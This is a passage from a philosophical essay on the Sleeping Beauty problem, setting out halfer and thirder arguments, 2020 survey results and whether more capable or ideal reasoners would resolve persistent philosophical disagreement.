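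With many duplicates, this resembles a general rule called the Self-Indication Assumption, under which you treat your own existence as evidence for theories with more observers, in proportion to their number. Bostrom's best-known objection to it is the case of the presumptuous philosopher. Physicists have narrowed the possible theories of the universe down to two, which they think are equally likely. The first theory implies a trillion trillion observers, and the second a trillion trillion trillion. The physicists are preparing a simple experiment to decide between them, but a philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already about a trillion times more likely.

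A similar problem could arise in cosmology. If the universe is infinite, it almost certainly contains infinitely many people in exactly your present state of mind. The thirder's reasoning would imply that you should be certain the universe is infinite before anyone has measured anything.

Thirders don't have to accept this. Brian Kierland and Bradley Monton, for instance, treat extra wakings of one person differently from extra people. Bostrom answers that the number of times one person wakes could depend on which physical theory is true, though he admits such cases are less realistic. A thirder who makes this distinction still needs to explain why it matters whether the wakings belong to one person or several, since Elga's steps refer only to situations that feel the same from the inside.

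Reasoning like Lewis's also leads to an unwelcome conclusion. On his answer, when Beauty learns that she is at the first waking, she becomes more confident that there will be only one waking. Similarly, people who learn that they are among the first 100 billion or so humans might become more confident that there will never be many more. This is the Doomsday argument, and philosophers first discussed the Self-Indication Assumption as a way to block it. So each answer to Sleeping Beauty, if generalized, leads to surprising confidence about how many people exist or will exist. Bostrom's double halfer avoids the presumptuous philosopher's conclusion, but only by treating conditionalization in the unusual way that causes trouble for Charlie.

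### What does Beauty learn when she wakes?

Two papers from 2026 apply Bayes' theorem, the formula behind conditionalization, and get different answers. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* defends 1/2. It argues that Beauty is certain to wake whether the coin lands heads or tails, so the probability of heads given that she wakes is (1 × 1/2)/1 = 1/2.

*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) defends 1/3 by adding an outsider called Prince Probability. Before he enters the laboratory, he knows that Beauty will wake at least once, and his credence in heads is 1/2. When he goes in and finds her awake, his credence falls to 1/3. This follows if he visits on Monday or Tuesday at random, without knowing the day, because he then has a 1/2 chance of finding her awake after heads and is certain to after tails. Given that she is awake, the probability of heads is (1/2 × 1/2)/(1/2 ×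 1/2 + 1 × 1/2) = 1/3.

Both calculations are correct, but the first uses the fact that Beauty wakes at some point, while the second uses the fact that she is awake *today*. Thirders say that the second fact is part of what she knows. Halfers can point out that the prince might have found her asleep, but she could never have found herself asleep.

That difference is real, but it is unclear why it should matter once the two have met. A halfer has to say that they may rationally disagree about the coin even after telling each other everything they know about it. Winkler reports that John Pittard, himself a halfer, thinks halfers must accept such disagreements.

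An older argument for 1/3, by Cian Dorr and Frank Arntzenius, also compares Beauty with someone who could have had different evidence. In their version, the researchers wake her on both days however the coin lands. If it lands heads, they tell her a few minutes after she wakes on Tuesday that it is Tuesday and that the coin landed heads. At first she gives each of the four combinations of coin result and day a credence of 1/4. When no message comes, she rules out heads-Tuesday and raises her credence in each of the other three to 1/3. Halfers usually accept this result but say the original case is different because Beauty could never have received such a message.

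### Should Beauty average her accuracy or add it up?

Schwarz defends Lewis but agrees with thirders that the evidence Beauty has on waking supports heads only to degree 1/3. He thinks rational people carry their earlier beliefs forward rather than working out their beliefs afresh each morning from the evidence they have at the time. In his view, Beauty has to decide on Sunday how best to carry hers forward when she may lose her memory.

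He asks which credence would make her most accurate. One common measure of inaccuracy is the squared distance between a credence and the truth. If Beauty wakes with a credence *x* in heads, her inaccuracy is (1 − *x*)² at the single waking after heads and *x*² at each of the two wakings after tails. She can combine these numbers in two ways:

- If she averages over the wakings in an experiment, she expects an inaccuracy of ½(1 − *x*)² + ½*x*², which is lowest when *x* = 1/2.
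- If she adds them up, she expects ½(1 − *x*)² + *x*², which is lowest when *x* = 1/3.

Schwarz prefers averaging because of a case in which a machine scans a sleeping man, destroys his body and rebuilds it on a moon. If a coin lands tails, the machine also builds a second copy on another moon. If the man adds up accuracy instead of averaging it, he should wake up 2/3 confident in tails. By the same reasoning, people who are unsure whether they are constantly splitting into copies, as one interpretation of quantum mechanics implies, should become ever more confident that they are, even if they learn nothing relevant. Schwarz thinks this is clearly wrong. This is a strong argument against adding, though a committed thirder may accept that waking up as one of the copies is evidence of more copies.

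Ackermans (2026), in *A Nightmare for Lewisian Halfers*, objects that Schwarz's rule is too sensitive to details. In Schwarz's version of the story, Beauty forgets Monday only if the coin lands tails. In Lewis's version she forgets it either way, so after heads she wakes on Wednesday remembering nothing since Sunday. Schwarz's rule then averages over Monday and Wednesday, which gives the Monday waking less weight and changes the answer from 1/2 to 1/3. In Elga's version, where the researchers also make her forget Tuesday, the rule gives 3/7. It is hard to see why Beauty's beliefs on Monday should depend on what she will remember on Wednesday.

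Ackermans also suggests repairing the rule by having Beauty average only over wakings that she can't tell apart, which makes the answer 1/2 in all three versions. But suppose the researchers tell her a little later on Monday what day it is. If she gives equal weight to how accurate she will be after that, the repaired rule makes her best credence on waking about 0.42, which neither side defends.

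### What if Beauty dreams?

Ackermans's main argument for 1/3 gives Beauty a lucid dream, one in which she knows that she is dreaming, early on both mornings, whatever the coin does. He uses Lewis's version of the story, so she can't remember Monday when she dreams on Tuesday. The argument has three steps:

1. While she is dreaming, her credence in heads should still be 1/2. If even waking up tells her nothing about the coin, as Lewis says, then a dream that she has either way tells her nothing.
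2. While she is dreaming, it might be Tuesday after heads, since the researchers haven't yet had the chance to wake her or leave her asleep. Her credence in heads-Monday must therefore be less than 1/2.
3. When the researchers wake her, she crosses out heads-Tuesday. Heads loses some of its share and tails loses nothing, so her credence in heads falls below 1/2.

If all four combinations were equally likely in the dream, ruling one out leaves each of the other three with a probability of 1/3. This resembles the argument by Dorr and Arntzenius, but halfers can't give the same reply because here Beauty still never learns that it is Tuesday and the coin landed heads.

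They could say that a Beauty who dreams is in a different situation from one who doesn't. Ackermans answers that a Beauty who didn't dream could still work out what she would have believed if she had, and asks why she shouldn't believe that now. This is a serious objection to Lewis's view. It doesn't affect Schwarz's version, in which Beauty keeps her memory after heads, so that a dream on Tuesday would include memories of Monday. Double halfers can also reject the argument, because step 3 relies on conditionalizing on what day it is, which they already reject.

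## Why is Sleeping Beauty still disputed, and what would a more capable species make of it?

Most philosophers who were asked about the Sleeping Beauty problem in the 2020 survey gave no answer. According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 1,131 people saw the question, which offered 1/3 and 1/2 as options, and 702 of them skipped it or said they did not know the problem well enough. Of the other 429, 28% accepted or leaned toward 1/3 and 19% toward 1/2.

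A forum post, *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, breaks down the rest. It reports that 40% were undecided, 8% found the question too unclear to answer and 3% thought there was no fact of the matter. It also gives figures for specialists, though only for those at departments similar to the ones in the 2009 survey:

| Group | People | 1/3 | 1/2 | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 429 | 28% | 19% | 40% |
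| All philosophers at the 2009-style departments | 191 | 27% | 20% | 42% |
| Epistemologists | 70 | 33% | 20% | 40% |
| Logicians and philosophers of logic | 28 | 36% | 14% | 36% |
| Philosophers of cognitive science | 18 | 28% | 22% | 44% |
| Decision theorists | 13 | 54% | 8% | 23% |
| Philosophers of mathematics | 6 | 50% | 17% | 33% |

Of the 13 decision theorists, seven (54%) chose 1/3 and one chose 1/2, which is too small a sample to show that the field strongly favors 1/3. Even if decision theorists in general were split 60 to 40 in favor of 1/3, a group of eight would favor it by at least seven to one about 11% of the time. Epistemologists, who study knowledge and rational belief, are a larger group. Across the whole survey, 69% of the epistemologists who picked one of the two numbers picked 1/3, compared with 54% of other philosophers. So specialists do seem to lean further toward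 1/3, but they are far from agreement. Among everyone who picked a number, thirders led by 119 to 80, which scores about 0.04 on the coin-toss measure of agreement, where unanimity scores 1.

According to the limits claim, temperament, training and similar factors fix people's opinions when the arguments are too hard. It is therefore slightly surprising that so many philosophers who knew the problem withheld judgement. But Winkler observes that nearly everyone who discusses the problem seems to have a strong opinion, so the long dispute is mostly among a few people who chose a side and published.

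Besides the various halfers and thirders, Winkler lists "dualists", who think either answer can be correct, "objectors", who think the problem has no correct answer, and "lessers", who say only that the answer is below 1/2. Winkler judges that thirders are ahead, and the halfer Joel Pust concedes that most writers on the problem have argued for 1/3. Frank Arntzenius began as an objector and became a thirder. But *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) reports that halfers and thirders are still debating, and papers from 2026 defend each side.

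### Is the problem too hard?

The mathematics is simple enough for humans. It consists of a few fractions, and even the longer derivations would fit on a page. When the two sides accuse each other of a mathematical mistake, they are usually calculating different things.

A recent example is *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds*, which defends 1/2. It objects that if waking up lowers Beauty's credence in heads to 1/3, then by Bayes' theorem she can't have been certain to wake after heads, which would contradict the story. The inference is valid if "waking up" means waking at some point in the experiment. But thirders mean being awake *today*, and they already accept that this isn't certain after heads, because today might be Tuesday.

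If the problem is too hard, the hard part must be judging which principles apply. Winkler describes an exchange that shows how difficult this can be. Roger White did not know what was wrong with Elga's argument for 1/3, but claimed that a natural generalization of it had an unacceptable consequence. Terry Horgan, a thirder, accepted the generalization and argued that the consequence was demonstrably correct. They agreed that the consequence followed, but disagreed about whether it refuted the argument or was something new they had learned from it.

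The answer may also depend on an older dispute about how to make decisions. Rachel Briggs argued that people should be thirders if they accept causal decision theory, which judges an act only by what it causes. They should be halfers if they accept evidential decision theory, which also counts what the act indicates about other things, such as what Beauty will do at her other waking. Vincent Conitzer disputed this. If Briggs is right, philosophers can't settle Sleeping Beauty until they settle how to make decisions.

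Halfers object that if Beauty can foresee having a credence of 1/3 in heads on Monday, she should already have it on Sunday. Better mathematics has helped with this objection. Winkler points out that the principle behind it is mostly a special case of the optional stopping theorem. Roughly, if your probability for something will be 1/3 whenever you stop to check, it must be 1/3 now. But the theorem applies only if you can recognize when you are supposed to stop, and Beauty can't recognize Monday unless someone tells her the day. If someone does, the theorem applies, and her credence in heads should be 1/2, as thirders say.

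This result modestly supports the idea that ability matters, because somebody with the right tools could state exactly a condition that people had overlooked in a plausible principle. It removes an objection to 1/3 but doesn't show that 1/3 is right. Winkler concludes that there is still no agreed general theory of credence and how to update it, and reports that Michael Titelbaum doubts there is good reason to prefer any existing framework for settling the dispute. People may be unable to judge between the frameworks because they aren't clever enough, or because there is no fact about which one is correct.

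### Is the question ambiguous?

Mutalik, *Quanta Magazine*'s puzzle columnist, argued in 2016 that halfers and thirders must be solving different problems, since both can do the mathematics. He compared the puzzle to a Necker cube, a line drawing of a box that people can see in two ways, except that people in each camp seldom manage to switch to the other view.

Mutalik locates the ambiguity in the words "landed heads". Suppose the experimenters mount the coin on a plaque, just as it fell, and lock it in a safe in Beauty's room. The question could be about the toss, in which case the answer is 1/2 because the coin is fair. Or it could be about how likely the coin in the safe is to be showing heads now. Beauty might open the safe in three situations and would see heads in only one, so Mutalik says the answer to this second question is 1/3.

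He supports this with an example from a time when six of the nine US Supreme Court justices had studied law at Harvard and three at Yale. If someone asks how likely it is that a random justice attended Yale, the answer is 1/3. Nobody thinks the question is about how likely the justice was to choose Yale as a young applicant.

Winkler replies that most mathematicians would not accept that equivalent events can have different probabilities. The coin in the safe shows heads if and only if it landed heads, and Beauty knows this. If she still assigns probability 1/2 to the coin having landed heads and 1/3 to its showing heads in the safe, she should be willing to pay 50 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if it landed heads, and to sell for 33 cents a ticket that pays $1 if it is showing heads. The payouts cancel, so she is certain to lose 17 cents. This objection seems decisive against Mutalik's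 version of the ambiguity.

One of Mutalik's own examples also undermines his position. A man on a beach sees double, but only when he looks at coins showing tails. He sees twice as many tails as heads and reasonably expects a third of the coins he finds to show heads. Mutalik says the man would correct this belief if he learned about his condition. But Beauty has known about the drug and the extra waking from the start. If she is like the man, she should already have made the correction, which would make her a halfer about the coin in the safe as well.

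A simpler version of the ambiguity remains. "How probable is heads?" could mean the share of wakings that follow heads or the share of experiments in which the coin lands heads, and both sides accept both figures. Mutalik cites Berry Groisman's view that the problem has two consistent interpretations and that each side is right about one.

*Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* tries to clarify the question by having the researchers ask Beauty, each time she wakes, which way she now thinks the coin landed. But this doesn't settle whether to count her correct answers by waking or by experiment. If she always answers "tails", over 1,000 experiments she will be right at about 1,000 of her 1,500 wakings. But she will be right in only about 500 of the 1,000 experiments, no better than if she always answered "heads".

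The dispute seems to be about more than which share to report, since separating the two shares hasn't ended it. Elga and Lewis both knew that the shares differ, but they still disagreed about how confident Beauty should be. They also disagreed about what she should believe after learning that it is Monday, when there is only one waking to count. Papers defending a single answer still appear ten years after Mutalik's column. Perhaps people are slow to recognize that they are answering different questions. But in the survey, only about one in ten of those who knew the problem called it unclear or said that it had no answer.

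### Do the two sides use different models?

Another possibility is that each answer is correct under a different assumption about the experiment. Winkler summarizes a 2016 analysis by Cisewski, Kadane, Schervish, Seidenfeld and Stern. They argue that 1/2, 1/3 and every number between them can be right, depending on whether everything Beauty notices, including minor sensations such as indigestion, is exactly the same on both days.

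Suppose Beauty wakes with a particular combination of sensations that has a small probability *p* of occurring at any given waking. She then asks how likely she was to have these sensations *at least once* during the experiment.

1. If the coin landed heads, she wakes once, so the probability is *p*.
2. If it landed tails, she has two opportunities. Let *q* be the probability that Tuesday's sensations match, given that she had them on Monday. The probability of having them at least once is *p* + *p* − *pq*.
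3. By Bayes' theorem, her credence in heads should be *p*/(*p* + 2*p* − *pq*), which simplifies to 1/(3 − *q*).

The answer is 1/2 if the two mornings are certain to be identical (*q* = 1), 1/3 if they are certain to differ (*q* = 0), and 0.4 if there is an even chance of a match (*q* = 1/2). For a real person, who would hardly ever have exactly the same sensations on two mornings, it would be very close to 1/3. When the researchers repaint the bedroom in one of 100 random colors, *q* is 1/100, which is why Beauty's credence in that case came to about 0.334.

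Winkler objects that this calculation uses the wrong probability. Beauty knows that she has indigestion *now*, not just at some point in the experiment, and the probability of having it at any particular waking is the same after heads as after tails. She therefore learns nothing about the coin from her indigestion and still has to answer the original question.

The approach also makes Beauty's credence depend on details that seem irrelevant. Winkler imagines a display in her bedroom that shows the number of days since the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs. She reads 24,120,373,498, which doesn't help her work out whether it is Monday or Tuesday. But because the display is certain to show a different number each day, it would move her credence from 1/2 to 1/3 even if the two mornings were otherwise identical. Winkler takes the display to support the thirders, because Beauty now knows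 that she is awake on that numbered day and did not know on Sunday that she would be. He suggests that she learns something similar by waking up even without a display to identify the day.

The analysis by Cisewski and colleagues has a further weakness as an explanation of the dispute. Elga and Lewis were not making different assumptions about how Beauty's experiences vary between awakenings. Lewis would have said that she learns nothing relevant to the coin however much they vary. Different models can produce different probabilities, but that doesn't seem to be why the main participants disagreed.

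### Do only decisions matter?

Armstrong (2017), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, asks what Beauty should do instead of what credence she should have. He argues that probability is the wrong tool for cases involving duplication or amnesia, because the usual interpretations of it fail there. If a probability is a long-run frequency, we have to decide whether to count wakings or experiments. If it is a degree of belief, a person who is 50% confident should expect to be wrong half the time, which could mean half of the times she is asked or half of the experiments.

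Armstrong's alternative starts with what Beauty cares about. Most people care about their future selves without thinking about it. But when Beauty wakes on Monday, she will soon forget the day, and it isn't obvious that she would give up a chocolate then to have three on Tuesday. Armstrong distinguishes a Beauty who adds up everyone's wellbeing, counting her two wakings as two people, from one who averages it. He also considers a selfish Beauty who cares only about the version of herself that is awake now, and one devoted to an outside cause, such as making paperclips.

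Suppose again that Beauty can pay *p* dollars at each waking for a ticket that pays $1 on heads. Under one of Armstrong's principles, she can commit in advance to a later choice, as long as she will remember the commitment and still have the same preferences. She can therefore choose a policy on Sunday, when everybody agrees that the probability of heads is 1/2.

If Beauty adds up the gains and losses from her wakings, she should pay up to 1/3 for a bet on heads, the same as if the bet counted at every waking. If she averages them, she should pay up to 1/2, the same as if it counted only once. These are the thirder's and the halfer's prices, but she reaches them without assigning any credence to heads when she wakes. Whether she adds or averages depends on her own aims rather than the bookmaker's rules.

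Armstrong also argues that nobody could work out Beauty's credence from her behavior. Suppose she is a thirder who considers only the ticket in front of her. Buying it is worth 1/3 × (1 − *p*) − 2/3 × *p* to her, so she pays up to 1/3. If she is instead a halfer who assumes that she will make the same choice at every waking, buying is worth 1/2 × (1 − *p*) − 1/2 × 2*p*, and she also pays up to 1/3. The thirder and the halfer would make the same purchases despite disagreeing about the probability of heads.

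If all that matters is what Beauty does, this is an excellent result, since people who disagree about her credence can agree about her bets. But it doesn't show that the question about credence is empty. Beauty might want to know how confident to be even with no money involved, and the averaging and adding rules would not tell her. Armstrong's approach also has trouble with selfishness. He says selfishness has two versions, which lead to different decisions, depending on whether psychological or physical facts make someone the same person. Some of the disagreement about credence thus becomes a disagreement about personal identity, another old philosophical problem.

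### Did philosophers create the puzzle?

Perhaps no answer to Sleeping Beauty is available because philosophers test their theories about it against intuitions that are unreliable in such a situation. Armstrong observes that our ancestors never had to deal with duplication, merging or engineered amnesia, so evolution gave us no feel for such cases. A commenter on a post by Wei Dai repeated a harsher complaint, that philosophers rely mainly on intuition and know almost nothing about how brains produce it.

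The same commenter also gave the natural reply. Philosophers use intuition because mathematics and logic start from axioms that people accept partly for their intuitive appeal, and because data need interpreting. Their reason isn't that they think intuition is especially reliable. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, even the rule for updating credences is disputed, so philosophers can't just apply it and ignore what seems plausible.

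The problem's history also makes it look less artificial. Winkler traces it to game theorists who wanted a theory of decisions for people with imperfect memories. Their example was an absent-minded driver who wants to leave the highway at the second exit, but can't tell the exits apart and knows he will forget whether he has passed one. He would rather miss both than take the first, so he plans to keep going. When he reaches an exit, he starts to wonder whether it is the second. The game theorists had found this gap in the theory before philosophers made the example cleaner and stranger. Three of the game theorists, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry, gave an argument of the thirder's kind years before Elga did.

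### Loyalty, first impressions and published views

In the same discussion, a commenter suggested that philosophers often take positions to signal group membership rather than to describe the world accurately, and gave political philosophy and the philosophy of religion as examples. Wei Dai replied that this might be true of those fields but seemed false of many others, and that it was hard to see what group anyone would signal by supporting one solution to Sleeping Beauty over another. Another participant then listed philosophical positions that may signal group membership, including views about consciousness and the foundations of mathematics, but not views about Sleeping Beauty.

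Wei Dai's reply is convincing about large groups. You can't infer how someone votes or whether they go to church from the fact that they are a halfer. Smaller groups are harder to rule out. Winkler has the impression that opponents of 1/3 see themselves as fighting the establishment, and a philosopher might enjoy being a rebel even in a debate that only a few hundred people follow. But this could hardly explain why people first disagreed about the problem, before there was an establishment to fight.

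First impressions are a more plausible explanation. People who think first about the coin will probably say 1/2, while those who think first about the wakings will probably say 1/3. Each can then find a respectable argument for what already seems obvious. Mutalik's comparison with the Necker cube fits this even if his account of the ambiguity is wrong. But a first impression shouldn't survive years of study without some further reason, such as the lack of a decisive argument against it.

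Philosophers' professional investment in their positions could also prolong the dispute. An academic philosopher in the discussion remarked that colleagues often give up on projects when the problems pile up but rarely say so in print, because few people want to publish or read a paper that only retracts a view. If so, the published record exaggerates how firmly people hold their positions. It would include a halfer's original paper and replies to critics, but not the halfer's later loss of confidence and move to another topic. This would help explain why people who publish on the problem seem so certain when so many of the philosophers in the survey were undecided. A simpler explanation is that people without a firm opinion don't write papers about the problem.

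None of these causes directly conflicts with the diagnoses above. For example, first impressions could decide people's answers because the principles are too hard to judge, or because the question has two good answers and people notice only one.

### Four things a more capable species might do

Nobody can consult a more capable species, so what follows is reasoning about what each outcome would mean, and not a prediction.

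**The species might agree on one number.** Suppose its members had a general rule for self-locating belief that gave 1/3 for Sleeping Beauty and also dealt with duplicates, a million wakings and the presumptuous philosopher. This would confirm that the problem was too hard for us, and it would be the best result for the claim that cognitive limits explain slow progress. Agreement without such a rule would be weaker evidence, because they might all say 1/3 just because counting wakings came naturally to them. It would also matter whether they could teach us the rule. If we found it convincing once we saw it, as people did with the condition on the optional stopping theorem, then our weakness was in finding the answer rather than understanding it.

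**They might show that the question combines several questions.** Einstein showed that the order of some pairs of distant events depends on how the observer is moving, whereas physicists had assumed that the order was the same for all observers. The species might similarly show that a credence after amnesia always depends on something we leave unstated. This would confirm the ambiguity diagnosis or, if the unstated thing were an assumption about Beauty's evidence, the diagnosis about models.

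If the species concluded that both answers are right, that would be mixed evidence that human cognitive limits explain the dispute. The species would have settled it, with neither side winning, but people have already proposed the same idea, so it can't be beyond human reach. If the species gave Groisman's explanation, then we failed to recognize a correct solution we already had, and a little more care might have been enough. A distinction that no human had thought of would be much stronger evidence of a limit.

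**A more capable species might stop using credences for cases like Sleeping Beauty.** They could decide what to do in every version of the story and see no further question to answer. This would support Armstrong and suggest that we were stuck because we were using a concept that doesn't fit the case. That explanation is closer to McGinn's view of philosophy than to the idea that we can't hold enough in mind.

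However, a more capable species might not owe its success to greater intelligence. If Armstrong is right that we lack good intuitions because our ancestors were never duplicated, then a species whose members were often copied, or often lost a day, might find the problem easy without being any smarter than we are. A much smarter species with bodies and memories like ours might still find it as confusing as we do. A species' success would support the claim that cognitive limits slow philosophy only if it came from better reasoning and not just from different experience.

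**A more capable species might remain divided.** Even after its members had separated all the meanings, listed the models and agreed on every bet, half of them might still think Beauty should be 1/2 confident that the coin landed heads. This would count against the diagnoses that blame ambiguity, models or a confusion about decisions, since they would have cleared all of those up. It would suggest that they started from different principles and that reasoning could not bring them together. It would also count against the claim that human cognitive limits explain slow progress, at least for this puzzle.

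A defender could answer that the problem was too hard for them as well. This might be true, but the defender could say the same about a still more capable species, and about the one after that. Unless the defender says in advance how much ability should be enough, no amount of disagreement among cleverer beings could count against the claim.

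## Could more intelligent beings still disagree about philosophy?

A species could become more intelligent and still disagree about philosophy if its members held different premises. Intelligence helps people work out what follows from their beliefs and notice when those beliefs conflict. But when two people dispute a premise, it may not follow from anything they both accept. If philosophical disputes depend on such premises, better reasoning might make each side's position more consistent without bringing them closer to agreement.

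The continuum hypothesis, the first of Hilbert's problems, is an example from mathematics. The hypothesis is that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of points on a line. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen proved that the standard axioms of set theory, if consistent, can neither refute nor prove it. A species that knew every consequence of those axioms would still need a new axiom to prove or refute the hypothesis. Philosophers also disagree about whether it has a definite truth value. According to PhilPeople, 38% of the 478 who answered this question in the 2020 survey thought it does and 29% thought it doesn't.

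In ethics, such cases may be common. Utilitarians hold that the right act is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. Kantians hold that nobody may use a person merely as a means. Suppose a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pushes a man off a footbridge into its path. A utilitarian will usually say to push him and a Kantian will say not to, although both have counted the lives correctly. In 2020, 56% of philosophers were against pushing and 22% were in favor. Being better at logic seems unlikely to change either verdict.

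### Four ways to miss the truth

Chalmers lists four reasons why people may fail to know a philosophical truth or to agree on it:

1. There is no truth in that area to know.
2. Both sides are right but use a key word differently, so they don't notice that they agree.
3. They lack relevant facts about the world.
4. They reason imperfectly.

Greater intelligence would directly fix only the last of these. If there is no truth about some question, a more capable species has nothing to find. Chalmers compares objective truth to a magnet that pulls opinions together, so we shouldn't expect them to converge without it. He has some sympathy with this explanation for ethics and for parts of ontology, the study of what exists. But it doesn't explain why philosophers also disagree about whether there are moral truths, which 62% thought there were in 2020 and 26% did not. A very clever species might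 agree that there are none and still live by different moral codes.

Greater intelligence is more likely to help with verbal disputes. One philosopher may call an act free if the person did it for their own reasons and nobody forced them, while another may also require that the person could have done something else given exactly the same past and laws of nature. Once they use separate words for these two kinds of freedom, they may find that they agree about when people have each. Chalmers thinks that many debates about free will are partly verbal, but that a real dispute often remains after people clarify their terms. The two philosophers could still disagree, for example, about which kind of freedom a person needs in order to deserve punishment. Chalmers finds it quite implausible that the mind–body problem, or many questions about what people ought to do, are merely verbal.

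Missing facts about the world are a different obstacle, because nobody can learn them by reasoning alone. Knowing whether the laws of nature are deterministic would help in the free will debate. Some interpretations of quantum mechanics are deterministic and others aren't, and several of them predict the same experimental results. Better instruments wouldn't help even a more capable species choose between theories that make the same predictions.

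Chalmers puts many of philosophy's hardest questions in the fourth group. He thinks an ideal reasoner (an imagined thinker with unlimited memory and time who makes no reasoning errors) could answer them, though no human has yet.

### What could an ideal reasoner work out?

This optimism comes from a thesis that Chalmers defended in *Constructing the World*. According to the thesis, an ideal reasoner who knew all the fundamental facts about nature could work out every other truth by thought alone. The fundamental facts are nature's basic properties and laws and how they are arranged. The other truths would include where the mountains are, who won the last election, whether anyone has free will and, if there is a truth about it, whether pushing the man off the footbridge is wrong.

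If the thesis is correct, the objection about premises fails. An ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian who knew the fundamental facts could both find out which of them was right. They could disagree only if there was no truth to find or if they meant different things by "wrong".

Chalmers grants that philosophers can deny the thesis. They might keep a weaker version by adding extra truths, such as a basic moral principle, to the fundamental ones. But then nobody could derive that principle from anything deeper, and even an ideal reasoner might be unable to grasp it. Chalmers concludes that if philosophical truths don't follow from a suitable starting point, we shouldn't expect a community of ideal reasoners to converge on them. A species that was merely much more intelligent than us would be no more likely to converge.

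The thesis is also weaker evidence than it might seem that cognitive limits explain slow philosophical progress. It concerns an ideal reasoner with unlimited time and memory, which no real species has. The thesis could be true even if the shortest chain of reasoning from the fundamental facts to the truth about free will had more steps than any living thing could complete.

### Same evidence, different beliefs

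Some philosophers, called permissivists, think that disagreement doesn't require a mistake, because two people with the same evidence can rationally hold different beliefs. In 2020, 70% of philosophers who answered a question about this view accepted or leaned toward it, and 19% were against it. Its opponents believe in "uniqueness". In Roger White's version, quoted by Titelbaum and Kopec, a person's total evidence allows only one rational attitude to any claim.

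Faultless reasoners might still disagree if they start with different credences. Suppose one has a credence of 0.9 in some philosophical view and the other 0.1, and both learn something that is twice as likely if the view is true as if it is false. By Bayes' theorem, each should double the odds they give the view. The first moves from 9:1 to 18:1, a credence of about 0.95, and the second from 1:9 to 2:9, a credence of about 0.18, so they disagree almost as much as before.

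More evidence of the same strength would bring them together, provided that each piece was independent of the others:

| Pieces of evidence | First reasoner | Second reasoner |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 0.99 | 0.47 |
| 7 | 0.999 | 0.93 |
| 10 | 0.9999 | 0.99 |

Scientists can often get ten pieces of evidence by repeating an experiment or trying a new one, but philosophers usually can't. Physicalists and many dualists, for example, expect the same brain scans and behavior. Evidence that is equally likely on both views would leave the two reasoners at 0.9 and 0.1, however much of it they collected. Intuitions are easier to collect, but they are seldom independent, since colleagues often share teachers and books.

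Scientific discoveries sometimes bear on philosophical questions. One example Chalmers gives is relativity, which counts against presentism (the view that only the present exists) because the theory has no single present for the whole universe. But philosophers usually need further premises to get from a discovery to a philosophical conclusion, and Chalmers observes that these are often about as controversial as the conclusion. In 2020, more than a century after Einstein published the theory, 18% of philosophers who answered a survey question about time still favored presentism.

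Reasoners can also disagree about which way the evidence points. Suppose the two of them read a new argument for the view. The first thinks an argument this good is twice as likely to appear if the view is true as if it is false. The second thinks defenders of a true view would have found a better argument by now, and so halves the odds that the view is true. Their credences move to 0.95 and 0.05, further apart than they began.

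Nielsen and Stewart, in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, show that shared evidence can make two ideally rational people disagree more, even when the supply of evidence is endless. Other theorems show that opinions merge in the long run under certain conditions. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Bayesian Epistemology* mentions the worry that these theorems are too weak for those who let people start with almost any consistent set of credences.

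### How far apart can faultless reasoners be?

It is easier to believe that credences of 0.5 and 0.6 are both rational responses to the same evidence than that 0.1 and 0.9 are. *Extreme Permissivism Revisited* treats differences in credence as far more plausible than the extreme case, in which the same evidence justifies one person in believing a claim and another in believing the opposite. The paper argues against the extreme case, which matters most for philosophy.

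Walker (2022), in *Epistemic Permissiveness and the Problem of Philosophical Disagreement*, describes an argument for permissivism in which two people judge evidence by different standards. The standards agree 98% of the time, and when they conflict, each is right half the time. Both people are highly reliable, so it seems rational for each to trust their own standard. But if philosophical disputes tend to fall within the other 2%, each standard does no better than chance in those disputes, and two people who realized this should both move their credences toward 0.5.

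Walker also suggests measuring how much leeway a disagreement requires by adding up the credence each person gives their own view and subtracting 1. Two hikers who are each 51% sure that a different candidate has won an election need a leeway of only 0.02. The two reasoners at 0.9 and 0.1 need 0.8, since each is 90% sure of being right. Four hikers who each back a different party with 51% confidence need 1.04, and each must be about 84% sure that any given companion is wrong, while granting that this companion has reasoned perfectly.

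Walker finds this hard to accept. Many philosophical questions have three or more rival answers, and it is more plausible that four faultless people could each give their own answer a probability of 28% and each of the other three 24%. If that is as far as faultless disagreement goes, a more capable species might still have rival schools of philosophy, but the members of each school would think their own view was probably false. Their disputes would remain open, though they would be much closer to agreement than human philosophers are.

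### Can intelligence correct a starting point?

The two reasoners never asked where their starting credences came from. In *Uncommon Priors Require Origin Disputes*, Hanson (2006) argues that rational people must take this into account. In a blog post about the paper, *Rationality Requires Common Priors*, he imagines that someone put a probe into your brain a few minutes ago and changed it at random. If you knew that one of your credences had come from the probe, you could hardly keep trusting it. Hanson's result is that reasoners who agree enough about the origins of their starting credences must have the same starting credences. If the two reasoners both believed that a coin toss had assigned them 0.9 and 0.1, they couldn't rationally keep those different credences.

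Intelligence might correct premises in this way, because a more capable species would probably know far more about how its members came by their beliefs. But people can judge the source of a belief only by relying on other beliefs, which have sources of their own. A Kantian might think her religious upbringing made her sensitive to a moral truth, while a utilitarian thinks it taught her a prejudice. Since they disagree about the origin of her belief, Hanson's result doesn't require them to agree.

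Greater intelligence would not help a mind that can't question its starting point. *Metaphilosophical Mysteries*, by Wei Dai, describes an idealized program with this limitation. Its starting probabilities cover only worlds that a computer could simulate. Every other kind of world gets a probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it, because Bayes' theorem multiplies the starting probability. The program might beat us at almost every practical task without ever taking seriously the idea that its world is not computable. It also wouldn't try to answer questions about what it ought to do, or find any of our answers persuasive.

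Wei Dai's intuition is that the program is defective. On this view, if its starting probabilities are wrong, they are wrong for any mind, and the program's inability to detect the error doesn't make the matter subjective. But Wei Dai asks how anyone could tell whether this intuition is correct. Rationality seems not to depend on human peculiarities, though morality may depend on them heavily.

The example doesn't show that a more capable species would be like the program. A species that learned about the world by trial and error, as ours did, would have needed to be more flexible than the program.

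### Would a perfect audience agree?

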